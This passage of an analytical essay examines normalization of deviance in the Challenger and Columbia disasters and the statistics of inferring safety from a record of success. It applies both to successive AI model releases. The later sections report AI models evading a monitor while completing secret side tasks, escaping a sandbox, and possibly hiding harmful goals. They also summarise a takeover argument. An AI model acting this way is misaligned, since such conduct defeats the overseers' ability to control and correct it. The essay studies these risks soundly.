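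The board's objection is therefore correct about what people believed, but Feynman was mainly criticizing how they reasoned. He described people concluding from a safe flight that the risk had fallen, which is not how a knowing gambler thinks. He argued that surviving the damage was poor evidence that the next flight would survive it. Before Challenger's last launch, seven flights had come back with damage in the field joints. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, and spins the cylinder before each turn, survives seven turns about 28% of the time. So those seven flights couldn't rule out a one-in-six risk of disaster on each flight with damage.

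The comparison with Russian roulette is inexact in one respect, because the player knows the odds are one in six and learns nothing about them by surviving a turn. NASA did not know its odds, so each safe return was slight evidence that they were better than engineers feared. NASA also had laboratory tests of damaged rings, although it relied on them too much.

Some people also saw the problem before the accidents. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly criticized Thiokol for flying without fear of failure. In 1999, more than three years before Columbia's last flight, NASA asked the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team to examine the shuttle program after several close calls. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the team concluded that the program was inappropriately using past success to justify accepting more risk.

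### The same pattern before Columbia

Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said the loss of Columbia had "echoes" of Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board organized much of its comparison of the two accidents around Vaughan's theory. The Shuttle's designers had predicted neither foam strikes nor eroded O-rings. In both cases, engineers decided after the first incident that the vehicle could tolerate the damage, and NASA then treated later incidents as evidence that the vehicle was behaving as expected. The board compared NASA's range of accepted experience to an elastic waistband that kept stretching to take in worse damage.

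Vaughan had also described how signals of danger could look harmless when they arrived, and the board applied her categories to both accidents:

| Kind of signal | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: good news follows the bad | Several flights without damage followed a damaged one | Launches without a known loss from the ramp followed each known loss |
| Weak: the event seems unlikely to recur | Engineers expected no repeat of the record cold before the January 1985 launch | Managers thought another strike as large as the one on STS-112 was improbable |
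| Routine: the event is so common that it seems normal | Erosion became frequent in 1985 | Repairing damaged tiles was part of preparing for the next flight |

Schedule pressure affected which problems NASA worked on. In the months before Columbia's last flight, NASA had lost time to cracked fuel-line liners and faulty propellant-system parts, and it had none to spare before the deadline for launching the space station section. It spent its time and money on problems it had labeled serious, so how it had labeled foam mattered long before anyone had to decide what to do about damage to the wing.

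The safety offices were too weak to challenge these labels. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before Challenger's launch. After the accident, the commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. The agency created a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a 1990 review by Congress's auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. During Columbia's last flight, safety representatives attended the important meetings but only listened and agreed.

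Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that NASA's reforms after Challenger failed because they mostly dealt with individuals and procedures. The agency transferred or retired the responsible managers, improved its records of anomalies and let engineers take part in the top-level reviews. But the commission that investigated the accident did not ask the White House or Congress to change the budgets and goals that put the program under pressure, and later cuts undid some of the improvements.

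The board overstated the parallel in one place. It wrote that NASA had first rated the booster joint Criticality 1, the more serious category, and later demoted it to 1R, much as managers downgraded foam from an anomaly to an "action". The Challenger commission's documents show that NASA instead raised the rating from 1R to 1 in December 1982. Managers carried on as if the joint had a backup, which still fits Vaughan's theory even though the official rating had become more serious.

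The board also noted differences between the cases. The booster engineers had left a record of growing concern, but the board found no such record about foam. NASA had also budgeted for damaged tiles from the start, so treating foam as a maintenance problem was only a small change.

Vaughan worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, and the board compared its evidence with her findings, so its conclusions do not independently confirm her theory. Even so, many people at NASA recognized the description. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'* (Hond, 2025), Vaughan recalls that at a lunch after the report came out, one woman burst into tears and said she couldn't believe NASA had done this again.

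### Fine-tuning and individual responsibility

The organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken proposed a related explanation in *Challenger: Fine-tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, eight years before Vaughan's book. They argued that repeated success makes people more confident that the next attempt will succeed. Managers then look for savings, for example by trimming a safety margin or speeding up the work, while engineers try to keep the system safe. Each adjustment is in effect an experiment, and the adjustments continue until something breaks.

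Vaughan's theory is about how people interpret a fault, and it would apply even if the hardware never changed. Starbuck and Milliken's theory of fine-tuning is about people making a system less safe by changing it. The foam strikes fit Vaughan's account better, since the tank shed foam throughout the program and NASA mainly changed how it classified the problem. NASA also cut its safety staff, which fits fine-tuning, because it assumed that contractors would take over the work with no loss of safety. The O-ring history fits both in part, since the joint was faulty from the start, but crews made the erosion more frequent by raising the leak-check pressure. The two explanations are compatible, and an organization that both trims its safety margins and gets used to damage is in more danger than one that does only one of these.

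Other accounts assign more responsibility to the people in charge. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the Challenger commission held that the managers in charge of the joints either knew of the danger or should have known of it. The charge that they should have known is compatible with Vaughan's evidence that they sincerely believed the joint was safe, because people can be sincere and still negligent if they had good reason to check a belief and didn't.

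Vaughan reports that when she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he said. He had a point, because engineers in the same culture reached different conclusions. Boisjoly and Ebeling considered the joint dangerous, and Rocha kept asking for pictures of Columbia's wing. Mulloy himself had once held up a launch for about two months over an eroded nozzle. The culture made it easier to accept the O-ring damage, but it didn't force anyone to do so.

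Vaughan agrees that organizations must hold people responsible, and she supports punishing people who cause harm. But she argues that a manager's replacement will face the same pressures. NASA's history after Challenger is some evidence for this, since the managers most involved had left their posts before Columbia, and different people made a similar mistake with foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also held that individuals remain accountable, but that replacing people wouldn't solve NASA's problems.

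### Can the theory be wrong?

The normalization of deviance is hard to test as a theory if people apply it only after disasters, when investigators can usually find an earlier warning that someone accepted. The board drew on Barry Turner's study of 85 accidents and disasters, which found that people had commonly overlooked or misread warning signs over a long period. But a study of disasters can't show how often organizations accept similar signs and nothing bad happens.

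Vaughan faulted the Challenger commission for a similar kind of selection. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch. Vaughan, however, also chose to study the boosters because one had failed. She found that NASA used the language of acceptable risk for parts throughout the Shuttle and put more than 700 parts in the same category of seriousness as the booster joints. If engineers routinely accepted anomalies in these parts and only a few ever caused serious harm, then NASA's acceptance of an anomaly is weak evidence of how dangerous it was.

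The theory is also very broad. Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that it applies "across the board", to families as well as to large organizations. Its five steps also describe good engineering. Engineers who find something unexpected should report it, review the evidence and decide whether to continue, and they should sometimes conclude that the original standard was stricter than necessary. The process becomes dangerous when the new standard rests on the last safe flight instead of on an explanation of why the damage is harmless.

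The theory would be a weaker account of the Shuttle accidents if private documents showed that managers called the joint or the foam unsafe while certifying it for flight. The closest known example is an e-mail in which Ham called the case for flying with foam loss "lousy". But she was criticizing the argument, and nothing in the e-mail shows that she thought Columbia was in danger.

Evidence that organizations under the same pressures generally don't drift would also count against the theory. NASA grounded the fleet in 2002 over the cracked liners, despite having the same managers, reviews and schedule. The board explained that the cracks were a strong signal because they were clearly connected to the loss of a Shuttle, while foam was a weak one. This is plausible, but it becomes circular if the only evidence that a signal was strong is that NASA stopped flying. In a fair test, people who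 don't know the outcome would grade a set of anomalies from the original documents, and researchers would then check whether the ones graded as ambiguous were the ones that NASA came to accept.

Vaughan did use evidence of this kind to reject a rival explanation, that NASA had a macho culture of risk-taking. She reasoned that such a culture would have produced few launch delays, but NASA had delayed Challenger's last launch three times and the flight before it seven times.

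In 1999, while the Shuttle was still flying safely, a team warned about arguing from past success. The warning partly answers the charge that people see the pattern only after an accident, though the team did not predict that foam would lead to the loss of Columbia.

### After Columbia

NASA removed the foam ramps from the bipod fittings before the next Shuttle flight, STS-114 in July 2005. On that flight, a piece of foam weighing about a pound came off a different ramp on the tank and missed the orbiter. NASA had examined this ramp before the flight and left it in place. The agency had often counted such misses as successes, but this time it stopped flying for almost a year and removed the ramp.

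Before the next launch, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and Bryan O'Connor, who was still its top safety official, recommended against flying because other parts of the tank could still shed dangerous pieces of foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could inspect the orbiter in space and wait on the space station for rescue if they found serious damage. NASA was again flying with a known fault, but this time the objection had reached the administrator, and his reasoning did not depend on the foam being harmless. All 22 flights after Columbia returned safely, but so had 24 flights before Challenger, so the later record is weak evidence that NASA had solved its problems.

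The question came up again with Orion, NASA's capsule for carrying astronauts around the Moon. On its uncrewed test flight, Artemis I, in 2022, the heat shield unexpectedly lost charred material in more than 100 places. NASA concluded in 2024 that gas trapped inside the material had built up pressure and cracked it, and engineers reproduced the cracking in ground tests. For Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, the agency decided to keep the heat shield already fitted to the capsule and change the re-entry path. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on STS-114, argued publicly that NASA still didn't understand the problem well enough to fly.

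NASA's decision follows Vaughan's five steps exactly, but that alone is little evidence of whether the decision was sound. NASA had a tested explanation for the damage, which it had lacked for foam before Columbia, and it changed the flight to reduce the danger. But it was accepting damage that the design had not allowed for, and no Orion capsule had yet returned from the Moon on the new path. One safe return can't show that the critics were wrong, because a single success leaves the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk at 95%. The case for flying depended on whether NASA had correctly explained the cracking and whether its ground tests matched the conditions of re-entry.

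## When a record of success is good evidence

Airlines made about 40 million flights in 2024, and seven ended in fatal accidents. A passenger who boards an airliner because earlier flights landed safely is arguing from past success, and in this case the argument is sound. The estimated risk from that record is about 1 in 6 million per flight, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 3 million.

The number of flights is only part of the reason an airline's safety record is good evidence. The next flight will use the same kinds of aircraft, crews and airports as the millions before it. Mechanics inspect the aircraft between flights, investigators study incidents that hurt nobody, and nobody redefines a fatal accident after the fact. Before Challenger's last launch, NASA had 24 shuttle flights to judge from, all launched in warmer weather than it expected for the next one. It also had a fault it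 couldn't fully explain, and it kept revising its standard for acceptable damage.

The Falcon 9 rocket's record lies between these. After its first failure, in 2015, every launch until flight 129 succeeded. Everett and Dezfuli had calculated that the rocket would need such a run to reach an estimated reliability of 99.3%. By mid-2025 it had flown about 500 times, with one more failure in flight, in July 2024. One failure in the 480 or so flights since 2015 puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. That rules out a risk of 1 in 10, the retrospective estimate for the early Shuttle, but it is about a thousand times too high to support a risk of 1 in 100,000.

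Even this count depends on the definition of failure. In September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad while crews were fueling it for an engine test, destroying the satellite on top. The rocket hadn't taken off, so the explosion doesn't appear in a list of flights.

### Turbine blades and flight software

Feynman wanted to know whether the weaknesses he had found in the booster program were widespread at NASA, so he also looked at the Shuttle's main engines and its computers. The engine program had loosened its definition of success in much the same way, but the software program had not.

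NASA seems to have started with an FAA rule for aircraft engines. The rule certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines each ran for twice that time without failing. Because technicians often replaced major engine parts, NASA began applying the rule to parts instead of whole engines. The FAA also counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, which gave the rule an extra safety margin because a cracked blade can run for a while before it breaks.

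Cracks then appeared in blades of the pump that feeds hydrogen to the engine, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A limit in the spirit of the original rule would have been half that, about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. It defended this by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, half of which is 1,900 seconds, above the limit it chose. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack found at 1,375 seconds could also have formed earlier, since the previous inspection, which found no crack, was at 1,100 seconds. Later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

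NASA also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. This definition turned a series of failures into a perfect record without any new tests. NASA reasoned that cracks were a maintenance problem because they grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true. Three engines had each run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and none had broken. But even if those runs count as 18 flights of 500 seconds each, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a cracked blade breaks in flight is still 15%.

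The flight software had more than 250,000 lines of code. Its developers checked each new line, then each module, then the complete system. A separate group then tested the software as if it were a customer, and took what Feynman called an "adversary attitude" to the developers. NASA treated any error this group found as very serious and traced its origin. The group had found errors only about six times in all the programming and reprogramming for new missions. NASA judged the software's safety solely on these tests, so it could learn from failures without harming anyone or losing a Shuttle. A clean result was also stronger evidence of safety because the testers had been trying to find errors.

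Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle program, which was an argument from past success. Feynman objected that a small change in one part of the software can cause errors in another, and that each new payload brought more changes. He thought NASA should save money by making fewer changes. NASA did not take the same care with some temperature sensors that fed the same computers. It was still using them 18 months after noticing they were unreliable, when two failed at once and it had to call off a launch.

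### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

It can be hard to tell whether a system succeeded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and judge it by a rule they wrote beforehand, which can't depend on the monitor's output. The reconstruction relies on a model of the traffic, so it can be wrong too.

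The record's level of detail also matters. A missed danger is worse than a false alarm, but some logs record only that the monitor made an error, not which kind. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them cautiously. A bare list of Shuttle landings similarly lacks detail.

### How much testing can establish

Regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems be extremely unlikely, and engineers usually interpret this as less than one in a billion per hour of flight. A limit this strict is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

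Their main result is that no feasible amount of failure-free running can establish a figure this low by itself. For an observer with no other information, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of a failure on the next ten-hour flight is therefore about 1%. The requirement allows 1 in 100 million for such a flight, so the test falls short by a factor of about a million.

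Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a sufficient test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, engineers would expect to run one copy for 1.14 million years before seeing a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and developers of such systems can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

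Fixing bugs along the way doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that each would keep improving at the same rate as when testers removed its first bugs. On that assumption, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The worst bugs show up first, and the rest appear more and more rarely. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

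Testing is more useful for a system that acts rarely. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second. If a system handles one input a day and engineers can test each in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing in Butler and Finelli's example shrink to 16 months. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, and faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With simulated tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are right.

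*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that when an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, further tests without a failure can eventually reduce the confidence that the evidence justifies, unless there is some chance that the software has no faults. This is presumably because a flawed program whose successes tend to repeat could also produce a very long series of successes.

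Engineers can learn much more from each test when they know what makes a part fail. After the Falcon 9's first failure, SpaceX tested thousands of struts like the one it suspected, and several broke well below the load they were supposed to withstand. Eighteen successful flights had not exposed this weakness. According to Everett and Dezfuli, SpaceX stopped using those struts and decided to pull-test each support strut before installing it. Software rarely allows this kind of test, because it usually fails on a particular combination of events, and testers often have no equivalent of a heavier load that would expose a hidden fault sooner.

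Engineers can work around the limits of testing by designing a plant or vehicle to rely less on any one program. Under British guidelines for nuclear power in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate backup systems.

### Adding other evidence to the record

If the record doesn't justify enough confidence, the rest has to come from other evidence, such as the system's design, how developers built it, or earlier checks. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to combine that evidence with the record. It uses the least favorable prior that fits a few defensible beliefs.

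Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million such miles are enough.

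The second figure assumes the least favorable prior, which puts the remaining 10% of belief on a car that is only just too dangerous. To get from 90% to 95% confidence, the odds in favor of the safer car must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death raises the odds by that factor, because the safer car would do it 99% of the time and the more dangerous one 47% of the time. Most of the final confidence was there before the car drove a mile, so the conclusion depends on how good the reasons were for the initial 90%.

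Bishop and colleagues also suggest asking for less. Instead of proving a tiny accident rate, a developer can show that an accident is unlikely over a limited period, such as the next year, and then use the safe operation in that period to justify a longer one. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault at all, and has no idea how dangerous it is otherwise. These are the chances of an accident in the next stage of use:

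| Length of the next stage, compared with the clean record so far | Starting from ignorance | Worst case, starting 90% sure of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 9% | 0.4% |
| Equally long | 50% | 2.6% |
| Ten times as long | 91% | 7.3% |

The length of a stage is measured in total use, so a developer who puts ten times as many cars on the road gets through the same stage in a tenth of the time. This means a fleet can grow faster than the evidence that it is safe. The method also can't make the first stage safe. Before there is any record, the worst-case risk is the full 10%, and the people on the road bear that risk while the developer collects the evidence.

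### Carrying a record over to a new version

Manufacturers often call a product "proven in use" when it has worked well elsewhere or in an earlier form. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) say one could reasonably find this rule too strict. A small change seldom ruins a system, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how much relevance it has lost.

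An assessor also needs to assume that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what happens when the assessor believes this but isn't certain. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the replacement fails every time. The expected failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.09%, about a hundred times that of the old system.

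That worst case is extreme, and a few tests of the new system are enough to rule it out. In a slightly less favorable example, where the assessor is only 99% sure about the old system, the worst-case figure starts at 11%. Ten clean tests of the new system reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. Further tests can't bring it below 0.1%, the old system's figure, unless the assessor has reason to think the old system might have been perfect.

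An assessor can start by assuming that a new version is as likely to be bad as the old one was, then update on tests of the new version. Littlewood and colleagues show that this can be too optimistic even if the new version is certain to be no worse. Tests quickly expose a very bad system, but a moderately bad one can pass many of them. If the developers' improvements turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one, passing the tests is less reassuring than it would have been without those improvements.

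An assessor might have several reasons to believe that a new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues consider the case strong when developers have only added an independent safety monitor, because any situation that makes the new system fail should also have made the old one fail. Removing known defects is another good reason, though fixes sometimes introduce new faults, and an assessor can judge how often from the developer's history. Better development methods are weaker evidence about a particular product, since a good process occasionally produces a bad result.

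A longer record for the old version doesn't always help. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 95% confident that a new version is no worse than the old one and 90% confident that each version is 100 times safer than required. The guaranteed confidence in the new version rises with the old version's clean miles until about 460 million, then falls. The better the old version is, the easier it is for a new one to be worse, and a general belief in improvement doesn't limit how much worse it could be.

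A developer may also point to a series of safe versions, but each version then counts as a single trial, however often people used it. By Laplace's rule, ten successful versions in a row leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next will fail. The rule also assumes that the new version resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure the similarity of two pieces of software. They accept that trust can grow over a series of small changes if each version stays in use long enough to build up its own record and engineers understand how the parts affect one another. Even then, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part that can't bear it.

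Boeing's 737 had been in service for almost 50 years when airlines began flying a new version, the 737 MAX, in 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both accidents, a new automatic control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The earlier 737s' record was good evidence about the parts Boeing had kept, but not about the new function, which those aircraft didn't have.

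## Successive AI models compared with successive flights

AI developers replace their models far faster than Boeing replaced the 737. A new model generation arrives every few months, usually trained differently and more capable than the last. No model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Some people take this record as evidence that the next model will be safe too, and some critics answer that NASA reasoned the same way about O-rings and foam.

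### The argument and the people who make it

In its simplest form, the argument is that people who warn about AI are crying wolf. In 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, at first withheld its text generator GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. It released the full model that November, and no disaster followed. More recently, Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* suggested that pessimists were changing their minds partly because a year of almost constant releases had done no visible harm. It also cited a growing view that progress was slowing, which the rapid advances of 2026 have since contradicted.

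GPT-2's harmless release refutes a warning about GPT-2. It says much less about warnings that concerned its far more capable successors.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. Their case rests on the history of other technologies rather than on a series of harmless AI models. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they infer too quickly from gradual effects that AI resembles past technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start is compatible with both views.

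In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected human-level AI to arrive as a sudden jump, which is why it treated GPT-2 so cautiously. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this policy iterative deployment.

Learning from each release is different from pointing out that nothing has gone wrong yet. A developer can learn a great deal from a release and still make the next model unsafe, just as NASA learned something about erosion from every damaged O-ring and still lost Challenger. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The policy of learning from each release works if the lessons carry over to more capable models and if the mistakes are small enough to survive.

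In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considered OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to where OpenAI put the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the company was leaning toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar demand for proof of danger on the night before Challenger's last launch. OpenAI doesn't state such a rule, though, and accepts that it may have to limit some future models to trusted users or not release them at all.

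### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set out the argument from earlier models in some detail. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it assesses whether a model called Claude Mythos Preview might be misaligned, which means that it acts against its developers' intentions. The most serious possibility is a model that consistently pursues harmful goals and hides them. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly for the following reasons:

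1. Earlier models, including the immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, weren't skilled enough to hide such goals reliably across heavy use.
2. If any of them had had such goals, Anthropic would therefore have expected to see warning signs.
3. It saw none after releasing them.
4. So its development process tends to produce models without such goals, and Mythos Preview came from a process that was similar in the relevant ways.

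Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and its February *Risk Report* (2026) both include the same step under the heading "Experience with prior models". In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its newest ones.

The absence of warning signs is better evidence of safety than a count of releases without a catastrophe, because warning signs should appear long before catastrophes do. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to show them. As an invented example, if a misaligned model would show warning signs 90% of the time and a safe one never would, seeing none favors the safe explanation by 10 to 1. If models become so good at concealment that a misaligned one shows signs only half the time, seeing none favors it by only 2 to 1. The argument therefore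 gets weaker as models improve at concealment, even if all of them behave well.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview showed a small move in this direction. In some of these tests, a model has to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. Mythos Preview sometimes escaped detection even while writing out long chains of reasoning, which no earlier Claude model had managed. Its success rate was still low, and Anthropic was moderately confident that the model couldn't carry out complex secret plans reliably.

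Anthropic also gave the continuity argument less weight than before, because the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Before STS-113, by contrast, NASA's tank manager argued that flying after another foam loss involved no added risk.

The outside check on the August version of the argument was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

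### Counting releases and conversations

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If the releases were exchangeable trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9% per release. Laplace's rule would give the next release a 1 in 22 chance of causing one. The 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster give similar figures, 11.7% and 1 in 26.

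A defender could argue for counting conversations instead of releases, since people have had billions of conversations with these models, but the next model will have a great many too. After 10 billion harmless conversations, the rule of three puts the upper bound on risk at 3 in 10 billion per conversation. If the 20 models had equal shares of those conversations and the next model gets the same share, it will have 500 million. At the upper bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe among them is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), which is again 13.9%.

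Dividing the record into smaller trials makes each trial look safer, but it doesn't lower the upper bound on risk for the next release as a whole. If use doubles with every release, the next model will have about as many conversations as all its predecessors together, and that bound rises to 95%.

This calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, although every copy of a model shares the same flaws. If a dangerous tendency appears only when a model gets a new tool or kind of access, a billion conversations without it provide no evidence about that tendency. Releases may not be independent either, because developers often sell several versions of one underlying model.

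| What counts as a trial | Trials without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound for the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Each family of closely related models | 5 | 45% |
| Each release by one developer | 20 | 13.9% |
| Each conversation, if the next model gets an average share | 10 billion | 13.9% |
| Each release by every developer | 200 | 1.5% |

The last row is the most favorable to the developers, and its count would be reasonable if they all built similar models in similar ways. Even so, a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe on this scale is far too high to be reassuring. Someone with good evidence of another kind could still justifiably believe the real risk is much lower.

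### Which releases could have gone wrong

GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs, but it couldn't have taken control of anything, whatever goals its training had given it. Its harmlessness is therefore no evidence about those goals, just as a Shuttle flight on which the foam ramp stayed intact is no evidence about whether the Shuttle could survive a foam strike. A model's safe record is evidence that its training and safeguards prevent a catastrophe only if the model is able to cause one. There may not have been any such models yet, and with no trials the upper bound on their failure rate is 100%.

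Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that researchers can develop control methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, and that those methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so. NASA could learn from the loss of Challenger and resumed flights in less than three years. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would be left to investigate the equivalent failure of an AI system. By the end of the shuttle program, crews faced about a 1 in 90 risk of a fatal accident on each flight, but hardly anyone would accept those odds for humanity as a whole.

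Their argument is hard to test, however. Someone can claim before every release that this model is the exception, and no number of harmless releases will refute the claim. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, named a temperature and a mechanism. A warning about an AI model is likewise more useful if it specifies a measurable ability and why that ability makes earlier experience a poor guide.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* directly compares AI releases with the Shuttle, arguing that each release without a catastrophe makes the next inadequately tested one seem normal. It likens Thiokol's overruled engineers to safety researchers at Anthropic, whose concerns appear in the company's system cards (documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and tests) while the releases go ahead.

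This parallel is fairly loose. NASA's top managers never heard about the dispute with Thiokol, whereas Anthropic publishes the concerns. A developer can also take a concern seriously and reasonably decide that it doesn't justify a delay. Better evidence for the charge would be cases where a developer relaxed a safety standard because earlier models had fallen short of it without doing harm.

### Capability as the untested temperature

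Challenger's last launch was 22 degrees colder than any before it. For AI models, the closest counterpart to temperature is capability, and almost every major release is more capable than any model before it. METR measures capability by the longest task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, a model released six months after its predecessor can handle tasks about three times as long. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

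Longer tasks expose models to situations that their predecessors never reached. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. The new model often kept trying, and on one task it found a way out after an hour. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior. The earlier models' clean record depended partly on how soon they gave up, much as the O-rings' record depended partly on warm weather.

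NASA had a temperature forecast for Challenger's launch, so it knew how far it was going beyond its experience. AI developers are less sure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Such tests are little help in judging how far a new model goes beyond earlier ones.

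Experts may also disagree about what the evidence shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that can automate AI research.

Capability differs from temperature in that colder rings sealed more slowly, while a more capable model may be safer in some respects and more dangerous in others. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Because Mythos Preview failed less often, Anthropic's staff gave it more access and checked on it less. Anthropic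 concluded that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be even riskier.

Some new models differ much less from their predecessors than others do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in test scores. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in tests related to chemical and biological weapons the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the more dangerous category. Reasoning from the predecessor is sound here because Anthropic measured the similarity instead of assuming it.

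Anthropic based its first risk report of this kind mainly on Claude Opus 4 and set conditions that a later model had to meet for the report's conclusions to apply to it (Anthropic, 2025). Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. If NASA had set such conditions for its boosters, a launch at 31°F would have needed a new analysis.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can still mislead, because small changes can add up to a large one, as happened with the O-ring damage that NASA accepted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the alignment update in the latest Claude system card as a "delta", a change from the previous assessment.

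### Models that recognize tests

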